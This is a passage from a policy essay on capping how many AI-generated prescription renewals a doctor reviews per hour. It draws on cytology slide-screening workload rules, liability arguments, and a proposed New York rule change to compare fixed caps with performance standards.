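Requiring a doctor's signature can shift blame to the doctor without reducing the risk to patients. If a company gives a doctor 300 prescription renewals to approve in the 252 minutes available for supervision, the doctor has about 50 seconds for each, which is not enough to look into anything unusual. If a patient is harmed, the record shows that a licensed doctor approved the prescription, but it may not show who decided that 50 seconds was enough or that the AI system had left out the detail that mattered.

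Stanford Law School reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its AI system. A court might not uphold those terms, and the company may have other obligations to its doctors and to the state. But if the terms held, an injured patient might be able to pursue only the doctor, and once doctors stop reviewing each prescription renewal, there may be no doctor who signed off on the case.

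The usual argument that accountability protects patients, because doctors who expect to answer for mistakes will refuse an unsafe load, depends on doctors recognising that the load is unsafe. In the middle three weeks, Elsheikh and colleagues asked the screeners in Indiana to go only as fast as felt safe. The fastest screener went from 98 slides a day to 121, and the share reported as abnormal fell from 11.7% to 8.2%. Of the other two, one also found fewer abnormalities and one found more, so the mix of slides may explain part of the difference. Even so, a screener's sense of safety doesn't look like a reliable limit on workload.

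The screeners were also free to slow down in the last two weeks, because nobody had set a compulsory minimum, but they set themselves a quota. Two of them used timers, and they stopped sharing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. Afterwards they said they had felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and that they couldn't have worked at that speed routinely. They weren't at risk of a lawsuit, and other staff rechecked every slide, so doctors with more at stake might behave differently. But doctors may also have an employer who objects when they slow down.

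Cytology rules put some of the cost on the laboratory when a screener exceeds the workload limit. Robert Bredt, who oversaw inspections for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the laboratory must rescreen every slide that person examined that day and prove it did so before it can pass the inspection. Rescreening 118 slides at 3.7 minutes each would take more than seven hours. A similar rule for AI care would give the company that sets a doctor's workload a reason to keep it within the limit, because the company would have to pay for a second review of that day's cases if the doctor exceeded it. The company has much less reason to do so if only the doctor is liable.

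### Fixed caps or performance standards

A regulator could cap the number of reviews per hour or require each service to show that its clinicians catch enough errors. US cytology rules do both. Laboratories may not use the cap of 100 as a target. They must also set a limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it every six months.

In practice the cap seems to set most screeners' limits. Bredt estimates that laboratories give 95% to 99% of screeners the maximum. One reason may be that the performance checks find so few errors. Laboratories recheck 10% of the slides that screeners call negative. If a screener examines 100 slides a day, ten of them abnormal, and misses 5% of the abnormal ones, the 10% sample would include one miss about every 20 working days. If the second reader notices only 30% of these, the laboratory would find about two in six months. It would find about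 four for a screener who missed twice as many, but chance could easily explain that difference.

Tests of individual skill may not help much either. Moriarty says that cytology's proficiency tests have mainly made people better at taking them, because the tests use unusually clear slides. She considers workload limits far more effective and one of the main reasons that quality has improved since 1988. This is an expert's opinion, not a controlled comparison, and laboratories introduced other checks in the same period. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about relying on performance standards before anyone knows how to measure performance.

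Moriarty says laboratories can treat a cap on slides as a target, and she recalls rumours of owners telling screeners they couldn't leave until they had done 200. Laboratories can also break a cap without noticing. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach, because checking means comparing each person's slides with the hours they spent on them, often with a calculator. AI services could avoid this problem because their software can record when a doctor opens and closes each case.

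The strongest objection to caps is that one number can't suit every clinician and every case. The American Academy of Family Physicians wants Medicare to let residents handle more complex visits without a teaching doctor in the room, once their training programme has judged them competent. It criticises "one-size-fits-all regulatory thresholds" and notes that a billing code can require doctors to sit in on one visit when a less experienced resident elsewhere in the clinic may need them more. Its letter doesn't ask Medicare to change the limit of four residents.

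The letter's evidence also concerns billing more than safety. When Medicare relaxed the rule during the COVID-19 pandemic, residents at one programme billed more visits as complex, while the billing of fully trained doctors hardly changed. This suggests that residents had previously recorded some visits as simpler than they were. The change in billing doesn't show whether patients did as well without a teaching doctor in the room.

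New York limits screeners to 80 Pap test slides a day, but a laboratory director may approve up to 96 for a screener with enough experience, documented accuracy and good test results. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and removing this exception. The change would match the federal maximum and save laboratories some paperwork, but screeners would no longer have to prove their accuracy before exceeding 80 slides a day.

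For AI care, a cap on reviews per hour would be the safer starting point. A state could enforce it from the first day, and a company under pressure to cut costs couldn't use favourable accuracy figures to avoid it. Performance standards would work better for lowering the limit at a particular clinic, or for raising it once a service had measured its detection rate. AI services have an advantage over cytology laboratories because they can pool results from many clinicians who review the same system. Pooling could give them enough planted errors to judge a workload, even if they couldn't judge each doctor.

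Moriarty suggests choosing the accuracy first and setting the limit to match. If a laboratory wants screeners to catch 95% of abnormalities, and they do so at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. Regulators would also need a way to revise the number. Birdsong (2012), speaking for a group of cytology organisations, asked the federal advisory committee for a process to change the maximum within a reasonable time when robust new evidence appeared. The manual limit is still 100 slides a day, as it was before the imaging systems existed, but an AI service may change its software several times a year.
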